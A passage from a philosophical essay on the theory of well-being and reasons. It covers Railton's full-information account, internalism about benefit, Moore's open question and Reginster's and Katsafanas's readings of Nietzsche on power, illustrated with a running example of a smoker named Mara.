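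Railton thinks we should believe in objective interests because they help explain how people fare. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state as Lonnie but wants clear liquids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Both men did what they wanted, so we can explain the difference only by saying that Tad's wants fitted his interests better.

Interests can also change wants. After the milk has made him worse, Lonnie wanders into a shop because he recognises a 7-Up sign, drinks several bottles over the day, and feels much better the next morning. After a few trips like this he may come to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, without learning why they help. Railton expects people's wants to move towards their interests in this way, since a species whose wants never did so wouldn't have lasted long. But he admits that many people live out normal lives without recognising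 some of their most basic interests.

Mara-Plus, Mara's informed self, knows vividly both how Mara will fight for breath at seventy and what the evenings with her friends are like. Most people's informed selves would want them to stop smoking, and Railton expects the informed self's wants to correlate well with what spares the actual self distress. But he adds only information, imagination and means-end reasoning to Mara's psychology, and these don't guarantee prudence. If Mara-Plus took in all the facts and still wanted Mara to keep smoking, stopping would not be good for Mara on Railton's theory, though it still would be on the function theory.

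The Mara with the brain injury is harder to classify. If the injury only prevents her from imagining her future, Mara-Plus can still imagine it and may well want her to stop. But if the injury destroyed her concern for her future, Railton's idealisation would not restore it.

Railton accepts a similarly awkward result, that cruel or philistine pursuits may really be good for some people because of how those people are made. He would rather call these pursuits morally or aesthetically bad than insist that they could never be part of anyone's good.

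### A good that is not alien

Railton deliberately tied benefit to motivation. In "Facts and Values" (1986), he wrote that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what that person would find "in some degree compelling or attractive, at least if he were rational and aware". He thought anything else would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". In *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (2013), Raibley quotes the passage and describes the requirement as widely accepted.

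Connie Rosati holds that something can be good for a person only if she is "capable of caring about it" (quoted in Raibley 2010, *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*). Reginster places nearly the same condition on what is valuable for an agent. Rosati's condition concerns things that are good for someone in themselves, so a person can benefit from medicine without caring about it for its own sake.

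An example from Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, shows the appeal of the requirement. People say that being a newspaper writer is good in itself for Samia. But writing gives her no pleasure, it leaves her depressed and drained, and she sees no value in it beyond the living it earns her. This makes their claim hard to believe. Hawkins quotes Shelly Kagan, who sees the same difficulty for theories on which certain objective goods benefit people whether or not they care about them. On these theories, someone could have all of these goods, and so count as extremely well off, while being utterly miserable.

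In "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996), Rosati argues that something can be good for a person only if that person is capable of caring about it. Her reason is that what is good for someone has to suit them, and nothing can suit a person who is incapable of caring about it.

A function theorist can agree that what is good for a thing must suit it, but deny that this always depends on what the thing can care about. Water suits an oak, which cares about nothing. Mara is an organism as well as a person with concerns, and her lungs are as much a part of her as her pride. To resist this, Rosati has to say that once a creature can care about things, nothing benefits it in itself unless it can care about that thing. This is plausible for careers and friendships, but much less obvious for breathing.

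One apparent counterexample is Hawkins's case of a man so severely depressed that he can't respond positively to anything. His family loves him and is trying to get him into a treatment programme. The treatment and their love both seem good for him, even while he can't appreciate either.

To deal with such cases, Hawkins distinguishes goods people already have from future goods. On her version of the requirement, something a person knows about is good in itself for her at a given time only if she responds positively to it then or has a continuing attachment to it. If she doesn't know about it, it is good in itself for her only if she would respond positively if she did. But a choice can be good for someone because of where it leads, even if nothing about it attracts her when she makes it. Maria has the talent to be an excellent writer but finds the early years excruciating. It is good for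 her to keep going because doing so will lead to things she will value.

The depressed man's treatment is good for him in the same way. His family's love is a harder case if it is supposed to benefit him today. Hawkins points out that real patients, even very ill ones, may never be this unresponsive. But critics of the requirement can reply that an imaginary patient is enough for a counterexample.

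Her distinction helps explain how stopping smoking may be good for Mara now even if no amount of information could make her want to stop. If she stops, she will be able to walk to the shop at seventy without resting, and she will probably enjoy it. Stopping could be good for her even after the brain injury, provided the injury destroyed only her concern for the future and left her able to enjoy an easy day when it came. Hawkins can therefore hold that a person's good must not be alien to her without requiring that she could be motivated to pursue it.

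### Desire-based theories of benefit and of reasons

One can accept internalism about benefit and reject internalism about reasons, though the two can look like the same view. Heathwood defends such a position in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*. He is attracted to the view that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want, but he is also inclined to think that desires never give anyone reasons. This sounds inconsistent, since he accepts that we have reasons to do what benefits us.

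Heathwood's explanation depends on the claim that getting what we want benefits us only if we still want it when we get it. Fulfilling a childhood wish to drive a fire engine at fifty, for example, does us no good if we have lost the wish by then. Our acts can affect only the future, so they benefit us by satisfying desires we will have later. We may not have those desires now, and we may not be able to reach them by deliberating from the ones we do have.

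Mara will want to breathe easily at seventy. On Heathwood's view, that future desire makes stopping good for her, which gives her a reason to stop even if nothing could make her care today. The reason is external, although the benefit comes from satisfying one of her own desires.

Sobel would still call this a desire-based theory of reasons, and his own transfer principle also gives people reasons to prepare for their later desires. Heathwood disagrees because the usual arguments for such theories support only reasons based on present desires. If a reason has to be able to explain what Mara does, or to move her after sound deliberation, the desires she will have at seventy may not give her reasons now. We also can't translate the claim that she has a reason into a claim about what she would want if she deliberated soundly. Naturalists who hope to explain the pull of a reason as the pull of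 a desire can't appeal to a desire she doesn't have yet.

Heathwood adds that a benefit consists in wanting something and getting it, so the desire is only one part of the benefit. Suppose that knowledge is good for us and gives us reasons to pursue it. Knowing something requires that it be true, but it doesn't follow that truth alone gives us reasons. Similarly, we can have reasons to bring about satisfied desires even if the desires themselves give us none.

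An internalist about reasons can also reject internalism about benefit, and say that stopping would be good for the Mara with the brain injury but would give her no reason to stop. Heathwood would object that benefit gives people reasons, but he assumes this, and a strict internalist about reasons will not share the assumption.

### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that every naturalist definition of "good" must fail. If "good" just meant "pleasant", as a hedonist might say, then asking whether something pleasant is good would be as pointless as asking whether something pleasant is pleasant. But it isn't pointless, and people who understand both words disagree about the answer. Moore thought any other definition would fail in the same way, because "good" is simple and can't be analysed. He called the attempt to define it the naturalistic fallacy. *The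 Many Moral Realisms* (2014) describes how the theories with the most attractive metaphysics suddenly seemed to depend on a fallacy.

Moore was writing about goodness in general, and he was sceptical of the idea of value relative to an individual. But we can ask his question about benefit too. We can sensibly ask, "Stopping would keep Mara's lungs working as human lungs should, but would it be good for her?" or "Mara-Plus would want her to stop, but would it be good for her?"

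Naturalists usually reply that two expressions can stand for the same property without having the same meaning. Whether water was H₂O was once an open question even for people who understood the word "water", although the answer was yes. Railton's theory is a claim of this kind, since he supports it by what it explains about people such as Lonnie and Tad. He also compares benefit with chemical valence, which governs how atoms combine. When physicists explained valence by the structure of the atom, chemists became more confident that it was real.

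This is a good reply to Moore's argument about meaning, but it leaves part of his worry unanswered. Someone who accepts the chemistry no longer wonders what water has to do with H₂O, but Mara could accept everything the doctor says about her lungs and still wonder why it should matter to her. Heathwood says that reasons have a kind of "oomph", as if they nudged us to act, which most natural facts lack. Facts about what someone wants have more of this quality than facts about lungs, which may be why Railton's theory seems less open to the objection than Foot's. However, the wants he relies on belong to Mara-Plus, not to Mara herself.

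### Whether the informed self knows best

By the mid-1990s, full-information theories like Railton's were "enormously popular" (Loeb 1995, *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*), but critics had begun to ask whether the informed self was a good judge of the actual person's interests.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind such theories as a bird's-eye view of all our possible lives. Suppose a woman could enter a religious order or follow any of several secular careers. Each life would change how she saw the others. To compare them fairly, her informed self would have to take in, from a single standpoint, how each life looks to the person living it. Rosati doubts that such a standpoint could settle what is good for her. Sobel made a related objection in 1994. According to Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Sobel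 thought that the limitations we remove from the informed self "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Someone who had vividly grasped every life open to Mara, including the most brilliant ones, might find her long evenings with her friends trivial, but it wouldn't follow that they were no good for Mara. Raibley reports the general worry that an idealised counterpart may be too different from the actual person to be a reliable guide to her good. For the same reason, critics think that full-information theories can violate Railton's own requirement, since a person could get exactly what her informed self wanted for her and not find it at all appealing.

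*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, by Zhuang (2025), applies the worry to things that are good in themselves. David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, which has only dull news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. Suppose that listening to music is intrinsically good for him. Zhuang asks how we could tell that David-Plus, his fully informed self, would want him to go. If we can't tell, Zhuang thinks the theory rests on what David thinks is good for David, which is circular. If we can tell because David already loves music, the value isn't independent of his mind. If we can tell only because David would love music once he was fully informed, that seems to have no authority over him, since he feels nothing for music now.

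Railton has answers to most of this. We can't predict what David-Plus would want, but that doesn't show that David's good depends on his opinion of it. Railton also never claimed that a person's good is independent of that person's tastes, only that it is independent of what anyone thinks it is, as a person's weight is. The last possibility is the serious one because it raises the old worry that the informed self cares about the wrong things.

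Part of Railton's answer is that Mara-Plus, the informed self, chooses on Mara's behalf. She must consider what she would want if she had Mara's tastes and friends. Railton concedes that Mara-Plus may be unable to set her own desires aside, and says we should allow for this as we would for an instrument that disturbs what it measures.

Railton also thinks we can often do without the imaginary person. We know fairly well how someone's desires would respond to one new fact. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Perhaps we could reach the fully informed Lonnie by a series of such steps, though Railton admits that this assumes their order doesn't matter. Lonnie is a persuasive example because he needs to learn only one or two things about his stomach. The theory is much less convincing when someone must choose between a convent and a career.

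On Rosati's remedy, which she calls two-tier internalism, something can be good for Mara only if she would care about it for her actual self under suitable idealised conditions. The conditions are suitable only if Mara, thinking calmly and clearly in ordinary life, would care about what she would want under them. This rules out any better-informed version of Mara whose views would mean nothing to her. But if Mara, thinking calmly and clearly, doesn't care what any better-informed version of herself would want, it is hard to say that anything she now rejects would be good for her.

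### The wolf that learns to reason

John McDowell raises a different difficulty for the function theory in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995). Wolves hunt in packs and need to cooperate to eat. McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It could then step back from its impulse to join the hunt, think of alternatives, and ask why it should join in. It might prefer to idle while the others hunt and still take a share of the meat.

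The fact that wolves need to hunt together doesn't settle what this wolf needs, just as the number of teeth human beings have doesn't settle how many Mara has. Before the wolf could reason, its nature simply moved it. McDowell's deeper point is that a wolf that can reason could accept that its nature calls for cooperation and still ask whether it should go along with its nature.

A function theorist might answer that the idle wolf is likely to starve if every wolf does the same, or that the others will drive it away. These are good reasons only for a wolf that wants to eat, and they fail if it can cheat without consequences.

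Foot's bolder answer is that reasoning is itself something human beings can do well or badly by the standards of their species. On this view, a person who sees that smoking is ruining her health but doesn't count this against smoking is reasoning defectively. Foot thinks that recognising a reason can give a rational person a goal, and that this recognition rests on the facts rather than on an earlier desire. Mara could reply that she doesn't care whether she reasons as human beings should, but she could say this about any standard of reasoning, including the standard of sound deliberation on which Williams relies. Foot's standard, unlike Williams's, doesn't have to begin from what she cares about.

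McDowell thinks that upbringing gives people a second nature, so that they learn to see certain considerations as reasons and can then examine each reason in the light of others. He denies that facts about a species could convince someone who stood outside every such way of seeing, but he doesn't conclude that nothing could answer the wolf.

Railton's theory still faces the wolf's question, even though it appeals to wants. He expects that if a person became vividly convinced that her informed self would not want her to have some desire, she would feel that this counted against acting on it. But he allows that the effect might be "merely psychological", and that neither reason nor logic need require her to change. So Mara could believe everything she is told about Mara-Plus and still smoke, without necessarily being irrational.

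So the doctor could be right about what is good for Mara without having shown that she has a reason to stop. Naturalists therefore have to say whether the fact that something is good for an agent gives that agent a reason to pursue it. If they say that the benefit alone gives Mara a reason, they are claiming that she has an external reason even if she could never come to care about the benefit, and they have to explain why it should count with her. If they say that it gives a reason only to people who could come to pursue it through deliberation, they have accepted Williams's condition, and the fact that something is good for Mara no longer settles what she has reason to do.

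## Reginster's two readings of "valuable for an agent"

Bernard Reginster faces the same problem in his book on Nietzsche, *The Affirmation of Life* (2006). He asks how Nietzsche could justify the claim that power is valuable, since Nietzsche denies that values exist independently of the people who hold them. If power is good for human beings because of the kind of creature they are, someone who doesn't care about power can ask why that should matter to her. If it is good because human beings want it, Nietzsche has to explain how wanting something could make it good.

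### Why Nietzsche needs power to be valuable

As Hussain explains, Reginster finds two kinds of nihilism in Nietzsche's writings. One is disorientation, the state of someone who concludes that there are no objective values and that nothing really matters. The other is despair. People who believe that suffering is bad and see that life always involves it may conclude that it would be better if the world did not exist.

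It is hard to be in both states at once, because anyone who despairs over life's suffering must think that suffering really is bad, and someone who has given up all such beliefs has nothing to despair about. Reginster thinks Nietzsche mainly wants to overcome despair, and hopes to do it by changing what people think about suffering.

Katsafanas (2021), in *Review of John Richardson, Nietzsche's Values*, describes Reginster's influential claim that the will to power is a will to the activity of overcoming resistance. A climber with this will wants to overcome difficulties on the way up a mountain, not just to be at the top, where a helicopter could put her. She therefore can't consistently wish that there were no difficulties. If that activity is good, the suffering it involves is not simply regrettable.

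But Nietzsche can't say that power is good if disorientation is the right response to the absence of objective values. Reginster thinks disorientation is the right response only if we assume what he calls normative objectivism, the view that a value has authority only if it is independent of anyone's perspective. One way out is normative subjectivism, his name for the denial of that view.

Hussain thinks Nietzsche instead accepts that there are no values and wants people to create "honest illusions" of them, which are like a fork in a glass of water that still looks bent to people who know it is straight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy* also treats Nietzsche as an anti-realist about value. Subjectivism could be a good view even if Nietzsche never held it.

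### Benefit and reasons to accept a value

From the passages that Hussain quotes, we can reconstruct two things that Reginster distinguishes and that "valuable for an agent" could mean:

- On the naturalist's reading, something is valuable for an agent if it benefits the agent, given the agent's nature.
- On the internalist's reading, something is valuable for an agent if the agent has reason to accept it as a value, given the agent's desires.

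The internalist's reading doesn't just mean that the agent values the thing, because people can have reason to accept a value they don't yet hold and can hold values they have no reason to accept. A man might prize his reputation for toughness only because he thinks it impresses his daughter. If it frightens her, he may have no reason to go on prizing it.

Suppose the doctor tells the Mara who nursed her father that her health is valuable for her, and she answers that it isn't. The doctor may mean that health benefits her, which is true at least on the function theory. Mara may mean that, given what she cares about, she has no reason to accept health as a value, and she may be right too. If that is what each of them means, their claims don't contradict each other, even though they sound as if they do.

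The Mara with the granddaughter wants to dance at the girl's eighteenth birthday, and this desire makes health valuable for her on the internalist's reading too, but in a different way. Stopping smoking would benefit her lungs even if the girl had never been born. Her reason to accept health as a value, however, comes from her desire to dance at the birthday, so perhaps she has reason to value health only as a means to that. The readings also differ about the cigarettes, since long evenings of smoking with her friends could be valuable for Mara on the internalist's reading, while a function theorist who looks only at her lungs will find nothing good in the smoking.

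Separating the two readings shows that some of the dispute between naturalists and internalists is about words. But Nietzsche wants his readers to change how they live, so he needs a reading on which calling something valuable gives them some guidance. Reginster thinks that whether a value judgment has authority depends on "contingent psychological features of the agent to whom it is addressed", which favours the internalist's reading.

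Hussain dislikes this talk of authority because, he says, it suggests that suffering could be bad and yet its badness could lack authority. He sees no reason to believe in such a gap, and would rather ask whether our value judgments are true. This seems right if we are asking whether suffering is bad, full stop. But the gap is easier to believe in when we ask what is valuable for Mara, because it can be true that stopping would benefit her and still be unclear whether she has any reason to care.

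### A desire she has or a desire she could have

Reginster states his internalism in two ways. He first says, in a passage Hussain quotes, that people have no reason to do something unless it would serve one of their desires, and he goes on to treat this as a desire they already have. Four pages later, he says that something can be valuable for an agent only if the agent is capable of caring about it or desiring it.

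Although the first formula is about reasons for action and the second is about value, they require the same of an agent's psychology as the desire and capacity versions of internalism, respectively. The first is therefore much stronger.

Suppose a retired judge who has spent forty years dealing with difficult people now wants to sit in his garden, and has no desire that meeting another challenge would serve. On the first formula, he has no reason to take one on. On the second, challenges could still be valuable for him, because he used to enjoy hard cases and is presumably capable of enjoying them again, and a bout of boredom might be enough to bring that about.

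Hussain notices the difference and thinks that his main criticisms apply to either formula. If Reginster is right that all human beings already desire power, the difference hardly affects Reginster's argument about power, since power then passes both tests. If he is wrong, a reader who has no desire for power can end the argument on the first formula by saying so. On the second, Nietzsche can continue the argument, but with less force, because it is much easier to show that the reader could come to care about power than to show that he has any reason to.

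Reginster also defines the relevant psychology broadly, to include an agent's needs and desires, patterns of emotional response, and inherited moral prejudices. Together these make up the agent's "evaluative perspective". Hussain objects that Reginster has moved from desires to full value judgments, which a Humean would not normally include. This is less of a problem than Hussain suggests, because Williams's motivational set also contains dispositions to evaluate.

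Reginster's mention of needs is more awkward, since Williams left them out of the motivational set. If a need gives a value authority even when the agent doesn't care about it, then Mara's need for working lungs is enough, and the internalist's reading becomes the same as the naturalist's. To keep the two readings distinct, Reginster has to mean needs that the agent feels, such as a need for comfort or recognition.

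### Why not appeal to human nature?

Reginster rejects a more direct argument that Nietzsche could have made for power. On this argument, human beings characteristically seek power, as owls hunt at night, and a human life goes well when it includes plenty of this activity. Reginster replies with Moore's open question. Even if we learned that seeking power is the function of human beings, we could still sensibly ask whether it is good to fulfil that function.

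Hussain replies that this objection also counts against Reginster's own reading of Nietzsche. At times Reginster's Nietzsche follows Schopenhauer, who wrote that we call "everything good that is just as we want it to be". On this view, we can settle whether something is good for an agent just by finding out whether it would help satisfy one of the agent's desires. But we can ask Moore's question here too. Mara wants another cigarette, but it is still an open question whether it would be good.

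A related problem, according to Reginster, is that Schopenhauer's definition seems to remove the difference between feeling inclined to do something and judging that we ought to do it. He finds a possible answer in one of Nietzsche's notebooks, where Nietzsche describes reason as a system of relations between passions and desires. Perhaps some desires stand in better relations to the rest than others do. If Mara's wish to see her granddaughter grow up fits with most of what she wants, while her craving for a cigarette interferes with it, then she could judge what she ought to do by the wish, and the craving would be a mere inclination.

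Hussain asks what makes the relations better. If the answer is a psychological fact, such as how many of Mara's other desires the wish supports, we can ask whether it is good to satisfy the desire with the most support. If the answer is an evaluative fact, such as that the wish is worthier than the craving, we need an account of what makes the wish worthier. That could still be an objective fact of the kind normative subjectivists hoped to do without.

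A subjectivist could borrow the naturalists' reply to Moore about water and H₂O, but so could a function theorist. The open question argument therefore gives us no reason to base value on desires rather than on human nature.

Reginster makes another objection in a note about Brian Leiter's book on Nietzsche. Leiter thinks that Nietzsche accepts objective facts about what is good for a person, and uses Railton's theory to explain them. Reginster takes such a theory to mean that things are good for creatures of a certain type when they help those creatures flourish. He argues that flourishing can guide us "only if it is itself valuable". Its value can't consist in helping people flourish, so it must have some other kind of value, which the theory doesn't explain.

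According to Hussain, this misunderstands what Leiter and Railton are doing. Reginster treats the things that are good for a person as means to a separate end, flourishing. But Railton's theory is supposed to tell us what is good for a person without qualification. If being a philosopher is good for Hussain, it is part of his flourishing. We don't have to show that flourishing is valuable before we can say that being a philosopher is good for him.

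Hussain is right about the structure of the theory, as we can see in Mara's case. Being able to walk to the shop and enjoy it is part of a good old age, so it would be odd to say that it was good for her only because it produced something else, her flourishing.

But this doesn't fully answer Reginster's point about guidance. Mara can accept that walking easily at seventy would be part of her flourishing and still not see why she should give up cigarettes for it now. She lacks a connection between this fact and anything she cares about, and Hussain's correction doesn't supply one.

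Leiter also thinks that, for Nietzsche, what counts as flourishing depends on the type of person. In a review of Leiter's book, Reginster objected that Nietzsche never divides flourishing by type and always speaks of what is possible for human beings as such. This dispute is mainly about how to read Nietzsche, but if flourishing did depend on a person's type, a naturalist could explain why a life of struggle might be good for a climber and bad for the judge in his garden.

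### What counts as a reason to accept a value judgment

The internalist's reading relies on the ambiguous idea of having reason to accept something as a value. A reason to accept a judgment might be evidence that the judgment is true, or some advantage in accepting it, whether or not it is true.

Suppose Mara's aunt promises her ten thousand pounds if she comes to believe that health is valuable. If Mara wants the money, the offer gives her a reason to try to believe this. But it has no bearing on whether health is valuable, since the aunt could have offered the same money for believing that health is worthless.

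Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind, and people can have such reasons for feelings and commitments as well as beliefs. If a demon threatens to torture your family unless you admire him, admiring him would be very useful, and you might even take a pill that made you do it, but he would be no more admirable than before. So it doesn't help to say that accepting a value is a matter of feeling or commitment rather than belief.

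The problem is especially serious for internalists, who usually explain reasons for action by saying that the action would serve a desire. If we treat accepting a judgment as an action, the same explanation implies that Mara has reason to accept that health is valuable whenever accepting it would get her something she wants. The Mara who nursed her father wants her doctor to stop lecturing her, and he would stop if she sincerely agreed with him about the value of health. It would be absurd to conclude that health is therefore valuable for her.

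This mistake is tempting in Nietzsche's case because he hopes that a new view of suffering will cure people of despair. Believing that suffering can be good might cheer someone up, but that is only a reason to want the belief. In his later work, Reginster looks more closely at the emotional needs that value judgments serve, and uses those needs to explain why people adopt them. Such explanations can support criticism of a value that defeats the purpose for which people adopted it. In *Replies to Wallace, Queloz, and Kirwin* (2023), Reginster mentions the concept of "self-undermining functionality", which he introduced to make sense of Nietzsche's critique of the ascetic ideal. But a value's usefulness to the people who hold it doesn't show that they are right to hold it.

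So perhaps a reason to accept a value judgment is evidence that it is true. We then need to know what would make it true. If Mara's desires make health valuable for her, we return to Schopenhauer's view and Moore's question. If something else does, it isn't obvious why a reason to accept the judgment should depend on what she wants.

Reginster's account of justification suggests another answer. He argues that it is rational to challenge a judgment only if there are actual grounds for doubting it, and that these grounds come from the agent's other commitments. If Mara thinks that health doesn't matter, and nothing else she thinks or cares about counts against this, then nobody has given her a reason to doubt it. This answer doesn't treat the usefulness of a belief as a reason to hold it. It also fits the internalist's reading well, because it makes justification depend on the agent's own perspective.

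But Hussain points out that a theory of what people are justified in accepting differs from a theory of what makes their judgments true. Someone in the Middle Ages could be fully justified in believing that the sun went round the earth, because nothing he knew counted against it. Similarly, Mara might be justified in thinking that health doesn't matter, even if it does.

Hussain suspects that Reginster has slid from internalism about value to internalism about justification, and thinks that internalism about justification can't rescue anyone from disorientation. Someone who believes that value judgments are about objective values, and that there are no objective values, has a strong reason to doubt all her value judgments. She found this reason within her own perspective, so it counts as a reason for her on Reginster's theory.

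Reginster might answer that nobody can question a whole perspective at once. If Mara set aside everything she believes and cares about, she would have nothing left with which to answer the question, or even to ask it. This seems true, but it doesn't help, because the sceptic about value keeps her ordinary beliefs about the world and about how people use words. She relies on these to question her beliefs about value, much as people relied on their other beliefs when they gave up belief in witches.

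Reginster takes a more ambitious reply from Harold Langsam, who argues that normative objectivism refutes itself. If the claim that only objective values are legitimate is itself a value judgment, and there are no objective values, then that claim isn't legitimate either. Hussain objects that objectivism, as a sceptic about value uses it, describes what people claim when they make value judgments. "People who call an act wicked mean to report an objective fact" is no more a value judgment than "people who call a woman a witch mean that she has magic powers". Langsam's argument would work only against someone who thought people ought not to hold values without objective support.

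Hussain grants that he hasn't considered more sophisticated theories of value judgments, and that one of them might capture what normative subjectivism was meant to be. On some of these theories, calling something good expresses an attitude rather than stating a fact. Subjectivists of this kind don't have to find a fact that makes the judgment true, but they would still have to explain why the demon's threat is the wrong kind of reason to admire him.

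### From "people want power" to "power is good"

Reginster says that his internalist principle, together with the claim that human beings desire power, "would lead to the conclusion that power is a good". We can set out the argument as follows:

1. Something can be valuable for an agent only if the agent desires it, or could desire it.
2. Human beings desire power.
3. Therefore power is good for human beings.

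As Hussain says, this argument mistakes a necessary condition for a sufficient one. According to the first premise, power would not be valuable for people who could never desire it. According to the second, human beings can desire it. These premises leave open whether power is good.

To make the argument valid, we could change the first premise to "whatever an agent desires is good for that agent". The conclusion then follows, but the new premise also implies that cigarettes are good for Mara. Leiter compares similar arguments by other interpreters to John Stuart Mill's argument for utilitarianism. Mill said that the only proof that something is visible is that people see it, and that likewise the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Critics reply that "visible" means "can be seen", whereas "desirable" means "worth desiring".

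A more modest premise would be that what people desire is good for them unless something counts against it. This fits Reginster's view that judgments stand until someone gives a reason to doubt them. Many of the traditional objections to power came from a morality that claimed objective authority, so if we give up objective values, perhaps those objections lapse and nothing counts against the desire for power. But the same would then be true of the desire for comfort, and of compassion, if people still feel it. The modest premise might show that power is one good among others, but Nietzsche also wants to use power to judge what people already value.

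Hussain argues that even if Reginster found a good principle linking desire to value, he still wouldn't have an alternative to normative objectivism. As an example, Hussain imagines being called a bad person because he covets his neighbour's wife. Coveting is a desire, so the truth of this judgment depends partly on what Hussain wants. But it also depends on God's commandment against coveting, which isn't up to him. Nobody would say that a morality of divine commands becomes subjective because one of the commands is about desires.

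One could object that the coveting example is unfair because Nadeem's desire is what people are judging, whereas Mara's desire is supposed to explain why the judgment that health is valuable has any authority for her. A different example avoids this objection. Suppose God had commanded everyone to pursue whatever they care about most. What each person ought to do would then depend on that person's desires, so people who cared about different things would have different reasons, but the authority of those reasons would still come from God.

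So even if nothing is valuable for agents who can't care about it, this could be an objective truth about value. Hussain suggests that Plato might be an internalist of this kind. To be a subjectivist, Reginster has to say that desires are the whole source of a value's authority, but his two formulas only describe conditions for it.

### Starting from what people already value

Other scholars read Nietzsche as some kind of internalist, and some try to explain how people could have reasons to change their values without appealing to objective ones. John Richardson does this in *Nietzsche's Values*. In *Replies* (Richardson 2021), he says that what people already value, together with certain truths, can give them reason to change what they value. They may learn that something is not a means to what they wanted it for. Or they may value something only because they believe God commanded it, and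 lose that reason when they lose the belief.

On this reading, Nietzsche appeals to the values of truth and power. According to Doyle, Richardson thinks these values are so deeply embedded in us that we have no prospect of changing them to escape the argument.

Guay (2021), in *Coulda Nietzsche Shoulda*, tests this reading on an imaginary man called Saul, who worries about being a good enough parent, votes only in presidential years and occasionally takes very long lunches. Nietzsche wants Saul to value power more. But if Saul already values power, he has presumably weighed it alongside everything else he values, and he is content with the result. Guay thinks that even if Saul values something, it doesn't follow that he should.

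Saying that Saul values power "deep down" doesn't help, because he also has some deep self-destructive urges that he would rather be without. Saying that he will see the merits of the new values once he has adopted them doesn't help either. Saul is afraid of becoming an old man who watches Fox News and holds values he now finds abhorrent, and if looking back with approval were enough, that old man's approval would count too.

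Richardson replies that Guay leaves out the valuing that goes on in Saul's body and drives, mostly without his noticing. These drives aim at power, which for Richardson means growth in control. Saul holds his conscious values because his drives take those values to be ways of growing. But drives can be mistaken, and Richardson's Nietzsche thinks they often are about moral values. If Saul learned that his conscience was holding back the drives that had led him to accept it, he would have a reason to revise it.

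This is a real way to correct a value, and it is close to what Williams would call discovering that an act won't serve one's end. But it relies on a psychological theory that Saul could reasonably doubt. Even if the theory is true, it explains why Saul came to care about being a good parent, and he may now care about this for its own sake. He could learn that his drives had led him to parenthood as a path to power and feel no need to ask whether it still gave him power.

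Katsafanas has a different worry, that Richardson's internalism starts from values rather than the full range of people's attitudes. He describes a religious ascetic who thinks sex is bad, feels defiled when he thinks about it, and avoids any situation that might lead to it. We can't say that he already values sex. But if he lost his dogmatic beliefs, his desires might stop seeming sinful to him, his conflict might ease, and he might come to value it. Katsafanas thinks this could support the claim that the ascetic should value sex, based on how his beliefs, desires and feelings fit together.

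The example shows how far an internalist can get from someone's present values by correcting their beliefs. But the internalist still needs a standard for preferring this way of ending the conflict, since the ascetic might also become less conflicted by taking a drug that removed his sexual desire. Being better informed is a plausible standard, because losing false beliefs corrects a mistake, while taking the drug only removes a desire.

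### Whether every action aims at power

In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), Katsafanas offers an argument that could connect wanting power with having reason to value it. He claims that aiming at power is part of what it is to act, so anyone who acts already has this aim. His argument therefore doesn't rely on human beings happening to desire power.

Robertson (2017), in *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism*, explains this kind of theory with an analogy to chess. Someone who pushes the pieces around without trying to achieve checkmate isn't playing chess, so checkmate is what philosophers call a constitutive aim of the game. It gives players a standard for judging their moves. People can avoid that standard by not playing, but they can't avoid acting, so if action itself has a constitutive aim, it gives everyone a standard they can't escape.

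Katsafanas thinks action has two such aims. When people act, they aim to approve of what they are doing, in a way that would survive learning what really moved them. They also aim at power, in Reginster's sense of meeting and overcoming resistance. The second claim comes from Nietzsche's account of drives. A creative drive disposes a painter to keep painting, so finishing one painting doesn't satisfy it, and she starts another. Katsafanas holds that drives of this kind motivate everything we do.

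The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who acts is committed to approving of the action, even in full knowledge of the motives behind it.
2. The will to power is among the motives behind every action.
3. So anyone who acts is committed to approving of the will to power.
4. Nobody who approves of an aim can justifiably refuse to fulfil it as far as possible.
5. So anyone who acts is committed to seeking as much power as possible, and to rejecting values that conflict with it.

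The first three steps are meant to show that everyone already values power in a way that no other value can match. Katsafanas also assumes that having an aim gives a person some reason to fulfil it, which gives him the sufficient condition missing from Reginster's argument. These reasons come from the agent's own aims, as internalists require, but everyone has them.

An obvious objection is that many actions don't seem to aim at overcoming anything. Katsafanas considers a man who lies on the couch watching a bad sitcom, and answers that even he must pay attention, hold himself up and resist the temptation to do something else. Silk (2013), in a review that shares the book's title, *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, suggests making the man lazier. His head is already at the perfect angle, and he is happy to let his eyes close or his mind wander. Even if he meets some tiny resistance,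 he doesn't seem to be aiming at it.

Katsafanas can also say that a small action gets its aim from a larger one. Moving a pen across a page is hardly a struggle, but it may be part of writing a difficult paper. Silk replies that this makes it too easy to establish that all action aims at power. Living one's life could count as one very long action, and everyone has to aim at overcoming some difficulty in life. If every part of an action shares the aim of the whole, then everything anyone does aims at power, including lying on the couch.

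The step from the first two premises to the third is doubtful too. People can approve of an action while rejecting a motive behind it. A woman might still be glad that she gave money to a hospital after realising that she did it partly to outshine her sister, without approving of the rivalry. Silk adds that aiming at something under one description doesn't mean aiming at it under every other. If he aims to help the neediest person in the world, who turns out to be his arch-enemy, it doesn't follow that he aims to help his arch-enemy. Similarly, someone could aim to approve of whatever moves her without aiming to approve of the will to power.

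The fourth step seems false as it stands. Silk points out that people can reasonably want to make money without wanting to make as much as possible. Robertson calls the same difficulty the "Why Bother?" objection. If watching television involves enough resistance to count as acting, a person who does it already fulfils the aim of action, and we need to know why he should fulfil it to a greater degree.

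Katsafanas answers by counting reasons. Someone who spends his life loafing has a reason against each hour of it, because he could have been doing something more challenging, such as philosophy. He may sometimes also have a reason to loaf, such as being tired. But the reasons that come from power are present every time, so in the long run they will outnumber the others.

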